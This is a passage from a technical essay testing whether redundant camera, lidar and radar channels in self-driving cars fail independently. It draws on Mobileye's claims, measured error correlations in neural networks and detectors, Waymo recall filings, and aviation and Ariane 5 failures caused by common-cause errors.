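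for some number *c*. It describes such errors as "one side *c*-approximate independent". If *c* is 1, there may be no more joint errors than independence predicts, and if *c* is 10, there may be ten times as many. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake, misses and ghosts. If each system makes each kind with a probability of at most *p*, the probability that the majority is wrong is therefore at most 6*cp*². For a target of one in a billion, the paper concludes that about 100,000 examples are enough to test each system, instead of a billion.

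Unlike strict independence, this condition allows some shared errors, and the amount of testing grows only with the square root of *c*. With a *c* of 100, the tests would need to be ten times as long.

However, the argument gives no value for *c*, and *c* is hard to keep small when errors are rare. By the correlation formula, *c* is about 1 + *ρ*/*p*. If *c* is 1, each system can make one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours and still meet the target. At that rate, a correlation of just 0.01 raises *c* to close to 800. Making the systems more reliable to compensate would increase *c* again. At the same correlation, they would meet the target only when each made one mistake of each kind in 60 million hours, with *c* at about 600,000.

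The difficulty example, where *c* is 70, shows why *c* tends to grow as channels improve. If better software halved the share of difficult frames, joint errors would also halve, but *p*² would fall by about two-thirds, so *c* would rise to 102. A value of *c* measured on an early version of the software may therefore be too low for a later one.

The paper supports its assumption with the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather, which affects cameras, but it can be misled by metal objects, which usually do not affect cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that the mistakes differ, because cameras miss objects while lidar detects nonexistent ones in reflections from particles in the air. It adds that these false detections in fog would make the vehicle drive slowly, so even an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous.

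This reasoning is plausible for camera and radar. For camera and lidar, it depends on the lidar's only errors being false detections. Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021), a trade-press overview, describes lidar as losing visibility in heavy snow and rain, so it could miss the same pedestrian as the camera. The physics also applies to only part of each system. Two systems may use different sensors but learn from the same labelled scenes or rely on the same map, and the paper offers no measurements of how often its systems would err together.

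### From three systems to two channels

Mobileye later moved to a design with a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, which it calls True Redundancy. According to its *True Redundancy* page, Mobileye built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The page claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel because each channel builds a full world model, while a design that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

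*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) sets out the calculation for Intel, Mobileye's parent company. A human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. Weast's goal for the automated vehicle is ten million hours between dangerous sensing failures, because even one accident per million hours would mean an accident every hour in a fleet of a million vehicles. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). Weast describes this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his figures it is 2,000 times safer.

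The calculation treats two failures as simultaneous if they occur in the same hour. If they had to occur in the same second, the result would be 360 billion hours instead of 100 million. The relevant interval is roughly how long a failure lasts, so an hour is a cautious choice for independent failures that last a few seconds. This choice adds no safety margin when a common cause makes both channels fail at the same moment.

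The result leaves a tenfold margin over the goal. To meet the goal, no more than one in a thousand failures of one channel can coincide with a failure of the other. If one in a hundred did, the vehicle would fail about once in a million hours. That would still be 20 times better than Weast's human driver, but he warns that this rate might be unacceptable in a large fleet. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand failures coincide would take about 30 million hours of driving, in which one channel failed about 3,000 times but never at the same time as the other.

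With only two channels, the vehicle also cannot take a majority vote. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses a danger only when both channels miss it, but it brakes for false detections from either one. Weast argues that unnecessary braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, however, counts hard braking at speed with a car behind as a possible danger.

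### Mobileye's current claim

In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye still claims a "quadratic improvement" in precision from a structure that fails only if two subsystems fail at the same time. It also says that its new imaging radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" compared with cameras. An improvement is quadratic only if the joint error rate is close to *p*². With any fixed positive correlation, the *ρp* term dominates as *p* falls, so halving each channel's error rate only about halves the joint error rate rather than quartering it.

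Chauffeur, Mobileye's planned system for private cars, runs camera perception and mapping on one circuit board and radar and lidar perception on another. If one board fails, the other can still work. But both boards use the same type of chip, so a flaw in the chip's design could affect both.

Mobileye is more careful in one respect on its safety methodology page than in its annual report: it puts "independence" in quotation marks and says that dividing the system by sensor type increases it. But it then explains independence as meaning that the probability of both channels missing a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. Using different sensors can reasonably be expected to make the channels more independent, but the product rule requires full independence. Neither this page nor the True Redundancy page reports how often both channels failed together.

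Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* quotes chief executive Amnon Shashua comparing the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. The comparison works well for software faults, since the two phones run different programs, but less well for difficult surroundings, because both phones can lose their signal in the same tunnel.

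After a Mobileye media event in Jerusalem, Yoshida asked in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (2018) how anyone could be sure that an automated vehicle's sensors were providing accurate information, and how developers could validate the safety of automated driving.

The assumption of independence was common well beyond Mobileye. Berk and colleagues noted in 2017 that the statistical models used to estimate test effort for driver assistance systems assumed that critical events were independent.

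In Mobileye's defence, a second channel can make a vehicle much safer even if the product rule is wrong. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect the radar or lidar, and if the two channels' misses had a correlation of 0.01, the second channel would still catch about 99% of the first's dangerous misses. Mobileye also does not base its whole safety case on failure rates. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient, and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks. The reduction in testing is the doubtful step, because it depends on the numerical value of the joint error rate.

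Developers can use redundancy and still hold each channel to the full safety requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, whose main channel combines all the sensors. A separate channel for each sensor checks whether the vehicle is violating a safety constraint, and the vehicle switches to a safe fallback path if at least two constraints are violated. The paper acknowledges that this redundancy stops a hardware or software error in one channel from affecting how the vehicle reacts. Under its interpretation of ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, each channel must still meet the original safety requirement by itself, so developers must build each one to the original level of integrity.

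## How correlated are the errors of real models and sensors?

A correlation of 0.01 was enough to remove most of the saving in test data, but nobody had measured that value. Engineers can measure the correlation directly if they have labels and the errors are common enough to count. The measured correlations are usually well above 0.1, although few come from driving.

### Two measures of shared error

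The Pearson correlation between two channels' errors can also be calculated when their error rates differ. With a joint error rate of *J*, it is

*ρ* = (*J* − *e*₁*e*₂)/√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

Error consistency starts from the share of frames on which the channels are both right or both wrong. Accuracy alone produces much of this share. Two independent channels that are each right on 95% of frames are both right on 90.25% and both wrong on 0.25%, which adds up to 90.5%. The measure subtracts this chance level and divides by the largest possible excess:

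error consistency = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

If the observed share is 97%, the result is 0.065/0.095, or 0.68. The value is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the channels always err together. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied to image recognition in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They found that neural networks with different architectures made very similar errors, but that the consistency between networks' and people's errors was little above chance.

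In the example, both channels are wrong on 3.5% of frames, 14 times as many as independence predicts. The Pearson correlation is 0.68, the same as the error consistency, because the two measures coincide when the error rates are equal. They differ when one channel is much better than the other. Suppose that A is wrong on 2% of frames and B on 10%, including every frame that A gets wrong. The Pearson correlation is then 0.43 and the error consistency 0.31. Both values look moderate, yet B is never right when A is wrong. The share of each channel's errors that the other also makes is therefore worth reporting too.

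Neither measure distinguishes two identical wrong answers on the same frame from two different ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov's *Mitigating potential deviations* describes late-1990s studies of character recognition in which this distinction affected how much a second channel helped.

### Programs written by separate teams

The best-known test of independence, which predates neural networks in cars, is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

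Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test inputs. The worst version failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs, and six never failed. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

Supporters of N-version programming, in which several separately written programs vote on the result, objected that the students had not developed their programs rigorously enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent, and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, later experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others also found correlated failures, and diversity can still bring significant gains, though usually much smaller ones than independent failures would give. One explanation they offer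 is that some parts of a problem are hard for every programmer, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### Neural networks trained for the same task

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether the errors of neural networks are any less correlated. They trained pairs of small networks on two public image sets, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and colour photographs of animals and machines from CIFAR10. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the starting weights. The table gives the range over the four combinations of architecture and starting method.

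| Training images | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same for both networks | 0.71 | 91.1–91.2% | 0.73–0.74 | 72.1–72.3% |
| separate | 0.57–0.58 | 89.6–89.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 66.1–66.3% |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors, while changing the architecture or starting method made almost no difference. Even so, at a correlation of 0.58, when one network misclassifies a letter, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if the errors were independent.

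The fall in accuracy is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they gave every network half of the training data to make the comparison fair. Two networks trained on different halves should then be about as accurate, on average, as two trained on the same half. The six-point drop on the photographs suggests that something else also changed, and networks might make less similar errors simply because they are less accurate.

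When the images were split into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty, the error correlation for networks trained on separate data was between 0.23 and 0.28 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident one. In that confident group, when one network erred, the other almost always did too. The confident groups presumably contain few errors, and some of these may be due to wrong labels that any good network would contradict. Still, the result suggests that high confidence in both channels is not sufficient reason to accept their agreement.

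Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks to err differently by penalizing each network for assigning probability to the other's wrong answer. On the letters, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. With the heaviest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from more than 91% to roughly 72%. A developer can always make errors less similar by making one channel worse, so a low correlation is of little use without the error rates.

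Adding more networks did not remove the shared errors either. Five ordinarily trained networks, each about 91% accurate on the letters, were all wrong on about 4% of the images. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about six images per million.

In the experiment closest to using several sensors, each of five networks saw three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from a different fixed angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the five networks that saw identical images of letters. The networks' individual accuracies ranged from 70% to 82%, but for 97% of the digits at least one network was right. If their errors were independent, networks with those accuracies would all be wrong on about 0.09% of digits. The observed rate was 3%, about 30 times as high.

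Different views probably explain much, but perhaps not all, of the lower correlation. The task was also harder for the networks, and correlation fell as the images became harder in the experiment with uncertainty groups. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that none of these results transfers directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than two views of a digit do.

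### When a majority is worse than its best member

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba and the University of Luxembourg have studied the same problem in the context of voting among models. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained three kinds of model to read handwritten digits: a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between classes). On 10,000 test images, the network made 109 errors, the forest 293 and the support vector machine 296.

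If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote would fail on about 15 images. At least two of the three models were wrong on 193, so the vote did worse than the neural network alone, which was wrong on 109. By Machida's counts, the vote could correct only 20 of the network's errors, because at least one of the weaker models was also wrong on the other 89. It also added 104 errors on images that the network read correctly but both weaker models misread.

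Using the models to detect errors worked better, but all three were wrong on 66 of the network's 109 errors, so disagreement among them was certain to expose only the other 43. Finding those 43 would mean reviewing at least the 373 images on which some models were right and others wrong, and the network had read 330 of those correctly.

Machida repeated the test on 2,520 Belgian traffic signs with three neural networks. All three were wrong on about 64 signs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A weak model could still be useful for a particular class of sign. The simplest network made almost twice as many errors overall as the best one, but it recognized all 45 stop signs, including two that both other networks got wrong.

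In their 2025 conference paper *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested three networks on 12,630 images of German traffic signs. The networks classified 96.0%, 93.0% and 92.1% of the images correctly. For each pair of networks, the researchers divided the number of shared errors by the number of errors the less accurate network made. This ratio averaged 0.44 across the pairs, whereas it would be about 0.05 if the networks' errors were independent.

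Their reliability formula nevertheless predicts that a vote among the three networks would be right on 98.9% of images. The overlap they measured rules this out, because it implies that at least one pair of networks must have been wrong together on at least 3.1% of the images. A vote that needs two correct answers could therefore be right on at most 96.9%, less than one percentage point better than the best network alone.

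The same group, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, also tested voting in simulated driving. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, they ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 object detector on the same sensor data in CARLA. They corrupted the weights of some detectors and found that three-way voting could tolerate one corrupted detector. This provides little evidence about natural errors, because the experimenters chose how many detectors to corrupt, while a half-hidden pedestrian can be difficult for all three at once.

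### Recording the same object twice

Interpreting evidence from real sensors requires distinguishing redundant data from independent errors. Data are redundant if two sensors record the same object. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, studied objects that appear in two overlapping camera images. They removed the duplicate labels, kept the more complete view of each object, and trained a detector on the remaining labels. In three overlapping regions of the public driving dataset nuScenes, a standard detection score that runs from 0 to 1 rose by 0.02 to 0.04. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, removing 4.1% to 8.6% of the labels barely changed the score.

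These results concern the value of duplicate labels for training and do not show whether a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will find the same pedestrian in the other. Weast points out in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that sensors with overlapping fields of view may not be independent subsystems, particularly if the software needs all of them to build its world model.

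Measuring independence takes a separate detector for each sensor, and labels to score both against.

### Do cameras and lidar miss the same objects?

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same nuScenes scenes and checked which of the 187,544 labelled objects each one found. An object counted as found if a detected box sufficiently overlapped the labelled one when seen from above.

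Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. Cao and colleagues do not calculate a correlation, but it can be calculated from these shares and from the corresponding shares at each distance.

| Distance from the vehicle | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
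|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The second sensor helps most close to the vehicle. Within ten metres, the camera detector found two-thirds of the objects that the lidar detector missed. Beyond 50 metres, it found only 6% of them. Distance makes detection harder for both sensors, since a distant object covers fewer pixels and reflects fewer laser pulses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance and apparent size influence camera detectors more strongly than lidar detectors. However, distance does not fully explain the correlation, because the misses are also correlated within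 every distance band. Objects at the same distance still differ in size and in how much is hidden from view.

The correlation also varies by object type. It is 0.49 for cars and 0.31 for pedestrians. Despite the lower correlation for pedestrians, both detectors missed 37% of them, compared with 23% of cars. The camera could help more with small objects, since 16.8% of traffic cones were revealed only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

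These miss rates are much higher than a vehicle could tolerate, partly because of how the study counts misses. It includes distant objects that pose no immediate danger, and it counts each object separately in every frame, so a car detected one second late still counts as missed in the earlier frames. If a camera detector detects a pedestrian but misjudges the distance, its box may not overlap the label, and the pedestrian counts as missed. The correlation for dangerous, lasting misses could be higher or lower than 0.40.

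The study may also undercount joint misses, because an object that left no usable trace in the camera images or the lidar points is likely to be missing from the labels as well. On the other hand, both detectors learned from the same labelled scenes, which may have made their errors more alike than those of two separately developed channels. The study does not measure whether both detectors report the same ghost objects, and it does not separate the results by weather or lighting.

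It also leaves out radar, which Cao and colleagues mention as a possible extension. There appears to be no comparable public measurement of how often radar misses the same objects as cameras or lidar, and so no public data for checking Mobileye's claim that its radar and cameras fail almost independently. The correlation between camera and lidar errors cannot test that claim, because radar measures different physical properties.

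Smaller studies contain examples of both separate and shared misses. *VaLID* (2024) reports objects that camera-based detectors found and a lidar detector missed. *CrossTracker* (2024) shows a car at the edge of the field of view that neither the camera nor the lidar detector found, so the tracking software had no detection to correct.

Sensors can also share errors that have nothing to do with the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental effects, such as the sun blinding a camera while the radar continues to measure distances. The assumption can fail if software delays or freezes the sensor data before the vehicle combines it, or if a calibration error shifts the sensors' measurements relative to one another. In the second case, each sensor still appears to work normally. A public dataset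 with carefully calibrated recordings will contain few such faults, so the correlations from nuScenes probably don't reflect most of them.

### Better models and shared components

If channels shared fewer errors as they improved, today's correlations would be a conservative estimate of future ones. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence on this by changing the camera detector while keeping the lidar detector fixed. The share of pedestrians that only the camera found rose from 6.4% with the weakest of three camera detectors to 13.7% with the strongest. Because the lidar detector's misses stayed the same, the share that both sensors missed fell from about 44% to 37%. This improves safety, but it does not mean that the errors became less correlated, because a better camera detector also misses fewer of the pedestrians that the lidar detector finds.

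Research on language models suggests greater similarity between errors. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a version of error consistency that accounts for whether the wrong answers match. Language models learn from much of the same text, so these findings may not apply to a camera and a radar. They are more relevant to two camera channels trained on similar images.

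Shared pretrained models could cause correlated errors in automated cars. These models are trained on large, general datasets, and developers adapt them or build on their output. *FOMO-3D* (2026) describes a driving detector that uses such models to recognize rare objects. It corrects various errors made by a lidar-only detector and by OWL, a general-purpose image detector. In one highway scene, however, all three detectors miss the same two traffic cones. The combined detector builds on the same kinds of input as the other two, so its agreement with them in that scene is not independent evidence.

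A general-purpose model can make channels more diverse if only one of them uses it. In *VaLID*, the general-purpose detector GroundingDINO drew imprecise boxes and reported ghost objects, but it also found objects that detectors trained for driving had missed. If both channels relied on GroundingDINO, they would share its mistakes and lose that advantage. Two channels can also share a pretrained model indirectly, if it produced the labels used to train both.

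*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* suggests training different sensor channels on independent datasets to support the assumption that the channels are independent. This fits Gottschalk and colleagues' finding that separate training images reduced correlation more than separate architectures did. If the channels start from the same pretrained model, however, separate driving data would remove only part of what they have in common. It is unclear how many commercial driving systems have channels that share a pretrained model, because companies seldom publish the origin of every model and label they use.

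## When have redundant channels been wrong together?

Correlations measured on test sets show how often errors coincide, but seldom why. Documented incidents reveal more about the causes, though they can't provide a rate because they include only the joint errors that somebody noticed, often after a collision or a complaint. Most of the road cases here involve Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis in the United States and must file its recalls publicly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The clearest case of two wrong channels overruling a correct one comes from aviation.

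### A bicycle that neither program detected

Both of Selva Kumar's driving programs missed a bicycle in the third simulated town, at twilight and in moderate rain. Neither world model contained the bicycle, so the miss could not lower the object count score or any other object score. A person noticed it while watching the simulator's own view of the road next to a display of the two world models.

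On the same route, LAV detected three vehicles ahead and to the left that TransFuser missed. A difference of three objects gives a count score of 0.25 if the channels' reports otherwise match. According to Selva Kumar, this kind of discrepancy should prompt a manufacturer to examine the sensor data and find out why one program missed the vehicles. The bicycle would not have prompted such an examination.

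Selva Kumar warns that his software may also miss a wide range of hazards if the driving systems are very similar. He adds that the safety performance indicators would still monitor the vehicle effectively. This is true of indicators that use only one channel, such as passenger comfort, but doubtful for the similarity scores, because two very similar systems would share more errors and so score higher.

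### Identical software in every car

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car coming up from behind predicted its motion incorrectly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records low relative speeds and no injuries. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car was carrying riders.

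These cars ran identical copies of one driving system, not diverse channels, and nobody was comparing their outputs. But if a developer had installed two copies of that software in one car, both would probably have detected the pickup and made the same wrong prediction. The object count, location and trajectory scores would then all have been high as the car drove into the pickup.

The two collisions happened minutes apart because all 444 recalled cars had the same defect and the tow truck was still on the road. Waymo calls the arrangement of the two trucks exceptionally rare, and its fleet had driven more than ten million driverless miles by February 2024. The company learned of the error from the collisions and finished updating the cars a month later.

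A software update can introduce the same error into a whole fleet at once. In mid-September 2025, Waymo broadly deployed a release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) counts 3,067 affected cars and reports no collisions.

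Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, from 22 September. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station aired video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and that the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated the rising number of such events and identified the cause. They deployed a correction in November, but NHTSA later began to examine whether it had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

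Two copies of the new release would probably both have driven past the bus. The previous release had the same feature but had not shown this behaviour, so running it alongside the new one would probably have revealed a difference. Comparing a new version with an old one can therefore expose errors that an update introduces, but not errors that both versions contain.

Waymo's errors in freeway construction zones also came in clusters. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software did not recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is a perception error. In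 either case, a second copy of the software would probably have planned much the same route.

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures, but the May events followed. Waymo began another software update on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The Straits Times reports that California later barred the cars from its freeways because of a series of such incidents.

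Channels can also share a bad plan even when their world models are right. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that was potentially too deep to cross. It slowed but did not stop. International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system as affected, so pairing one with the other might not have helped.

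If two channels shared this response, both world models would contain the water and both plans would lead through it, so the similarity scores would be high. Daruma, which checks every plan for danger in every world model, could raise an alarm only if its risk calculation treated deep water as a danger.

### Shared maps, categories and labels

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

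- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception software gave the pole a low damage score, which presumably estimates how harmful it would be to hit an object
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away

The map and the perception software were two safeguards, either of which could have prevented the collision, but they failed in different ways at the same place. If the car had had a second channel with its own perception software but the same map, the same edge would have been missing from both channels. Comparing them would have revealed the problem only if the second channel had rated the pole as more dangerous and planned a different path. Instead, the collision exposed the error, and Waymo updated both the software and the map for 672 cars.

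A map error also persists, so every car using that map has the same wrong information each time it passes. Agreement between the channels on a thousand journeys is therefore no more reassuring than agreement on one. By contrast, a lens flare that hides a pedestrian can disappear when the car moves a few metres.

A shared list of object categories could have a similar effect. If neither channel has a suitable category for an object, both may assign it to the same wrong one or ignore it. A May 2025 recall comes close to an example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles, and ItsRecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2025) describes the defect as a risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. A missing category could explain the defect, but the sensors might instead have picked up too little of a thin chain, or the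 software might have detected the barriers and still planned a path through them.

Errors from shared training labels are even harder to document from outside a company. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect. Waymo marked it "not reported" in its filings on the pickup and the utility pole, and left it empty in those on the school buses, the flooded road and the construction zones. Waymo explained the cause elsewhere in the school bus filing, but none of the five filings mentions training data. Systematic labelling errors could have contributed to some of these defects without anyone outside Waymo being able to tell.

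### Conditions that affect several sensors

It is hard to find well-documented crashes in which low sun, fog or spray misled several kinds of sensor at once. Proving this would require each sensor's output from just before the crash, which companies seldom publish. However, researchers have demonstrated attacks that hide an object from a camera and a lidar at the same time.

A shared condition can also come from outside the vehicles. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK. Stopping can be a cautious response for one car, but it can block streets when many cars do it at once. Other drivers could see this failure immediately, whereas two channels can both miss a pedestrian without anyone noticing if no harm follows.

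Aviation has better records of shared conditions because aircraft carry flight recorders and official investigators publish what each sensor measured. In one Australian incident, blocked drain holes trapped water in the probes that measure airspeed, and all three airspeed systems gave wrong values at various times during take-off and climb. The transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that the crew did not notice them but the aircraft's automatic comparison detected them. The autopilot disconnected, and an alert instructed the crew to cross-check the three readings, although other messages initially displaced it from the screen. The comparison worked despite the common cause because the systems' errors differed.

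### Two frozen sensors against a correct one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle exceeds a limit. About eight minutes into the flight, two of the sensors froze while the third kept working. The frozen sensors gave constant readings of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigator (BFU, 2015).

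Comparing the two frozen sensors would have shown excellent agreement. Selva Kumar's formula for headings gives a difference of 0.4 degrees a score of 0.998.

The computers also checked each sensor against the average of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. When two sensors give the same wrong reading, the correct one deviates twice as far from the average as each of the others, so it reaches the limit for rejection first. For example, if both frozen sensors show 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5 degrees, the average is 3.5 degrees. The correct sensor then deviates by two degrees and each frozen one by only one.

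The computers were not using the third sensor anyway, because they used only the first two as long as those passed the check. The angle at which the computers lower the nose becomes smaller as an aircraft flies faster. By 08:03 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the false reading of about 4.5 that the computers still had. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the nose dropped, and pulling the stick back three-quarters of the way did not stop it. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the autopilot was disengaged, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was the only correct one.

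The captain pulled the stick fully back and levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet, 4,000 feet lower than before. He then had to keep pulling to hold that altitude. The aircraft had automatically sent the readings of all three sensors to the airline's technicians. At first they suggested switching off the third sensor's data unit if necessary, because of an onboard fault message about that sensor. The crew switched it off, saw no change, and turned it back on.

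At 08:52, the technicians wrote that the other two sensors might be frozen. Seven minutes later, the crew turned off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so this made them switch to a mode without the automatic protection, and the captain no longer had to pull back on the stick. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

Checking each sensor individually could have raised suspicion much earlier, because a real angle of attack varies during flight. Unusually steady scores were a similar clue that the vehicle in Selva Kumar's fourth town was stuck after a collision. BFU received analyses of airlines' flight data, done to find individual sensors whose readings stayed constant when they should have varied. Airbus also published an emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three data units, and Europe's aviation regulator made it mandatory.

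Six years earlier, on 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled at low altitude near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. Two frozen angle-of-attack sensors contributed to the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before, and it froze at altitude. Albright (2016), drawing on the official investigation, reports that the sensors stuck in almost identical positions. Both failed because of the rinse, not because of a shared electrical or software fault.

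Vehicle designers can build in a similar preference for one source. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental golf cart that measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels cannot produce a majority, so the cart used the lidar's measurement and checked it against the camera's. They note that this arrangement is undermined if the camera is right when the lidar is wrong. The check also cannot detect an error if both sensors give the same wrong distance.

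### A backup with the same software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, and the second ran continuously as a backup. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the official inquiry, the rocket flew normally for 36 seconds, then both systems failed at the same time.

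*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, states that the rocket's active and backup systems had identical hardware and software. The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The backup therefore shut down, and the active system did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active system as flight data and steered the rocket sharply off course.

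The software came from Ariane 4, which flew at a much lower horizontal speed early in flight than Ariane 5. Furniss reports that nobody had tested the system for the new rocket's launch conditions. The conversion was part of an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. The first item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch that function off at that point.

Before the failure, comparing the two systems would have shown agreement and no sign that both were about to stop. Afterwards there was no working system to switch to. The backup could have survived a random hardware fault in the active system, the kind of failure its designers had in mind, but not an error in the software both systems shared. Non-diverse backup computers also failed in the same way as the primary systems in the North American blackout of 2003, according to Bloomfield and colleagues.

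### Looking for common causes in advance

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, requires developers who rely on redundancy to carry out a dependent failure analysis. It divides dependent failures into common cause failures, where one event or root cause makes several elements fail, and cascading failures, where one element's failure causes another to fail. Two elements are independent if no dependent failure between them could violate a safety goal.

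In practice, engineers identify the elements that are supposed to back each other up and look for anything that could link their failures. For each plausible link, they change the design or explain why the existing safeguards are sufficient. The table shows how some typical links could affect two driving channels.

| Possible link | Question to ask about the channels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical components | Do both run the same program or use the same type of chip? | Ariane 5's two reference systems |
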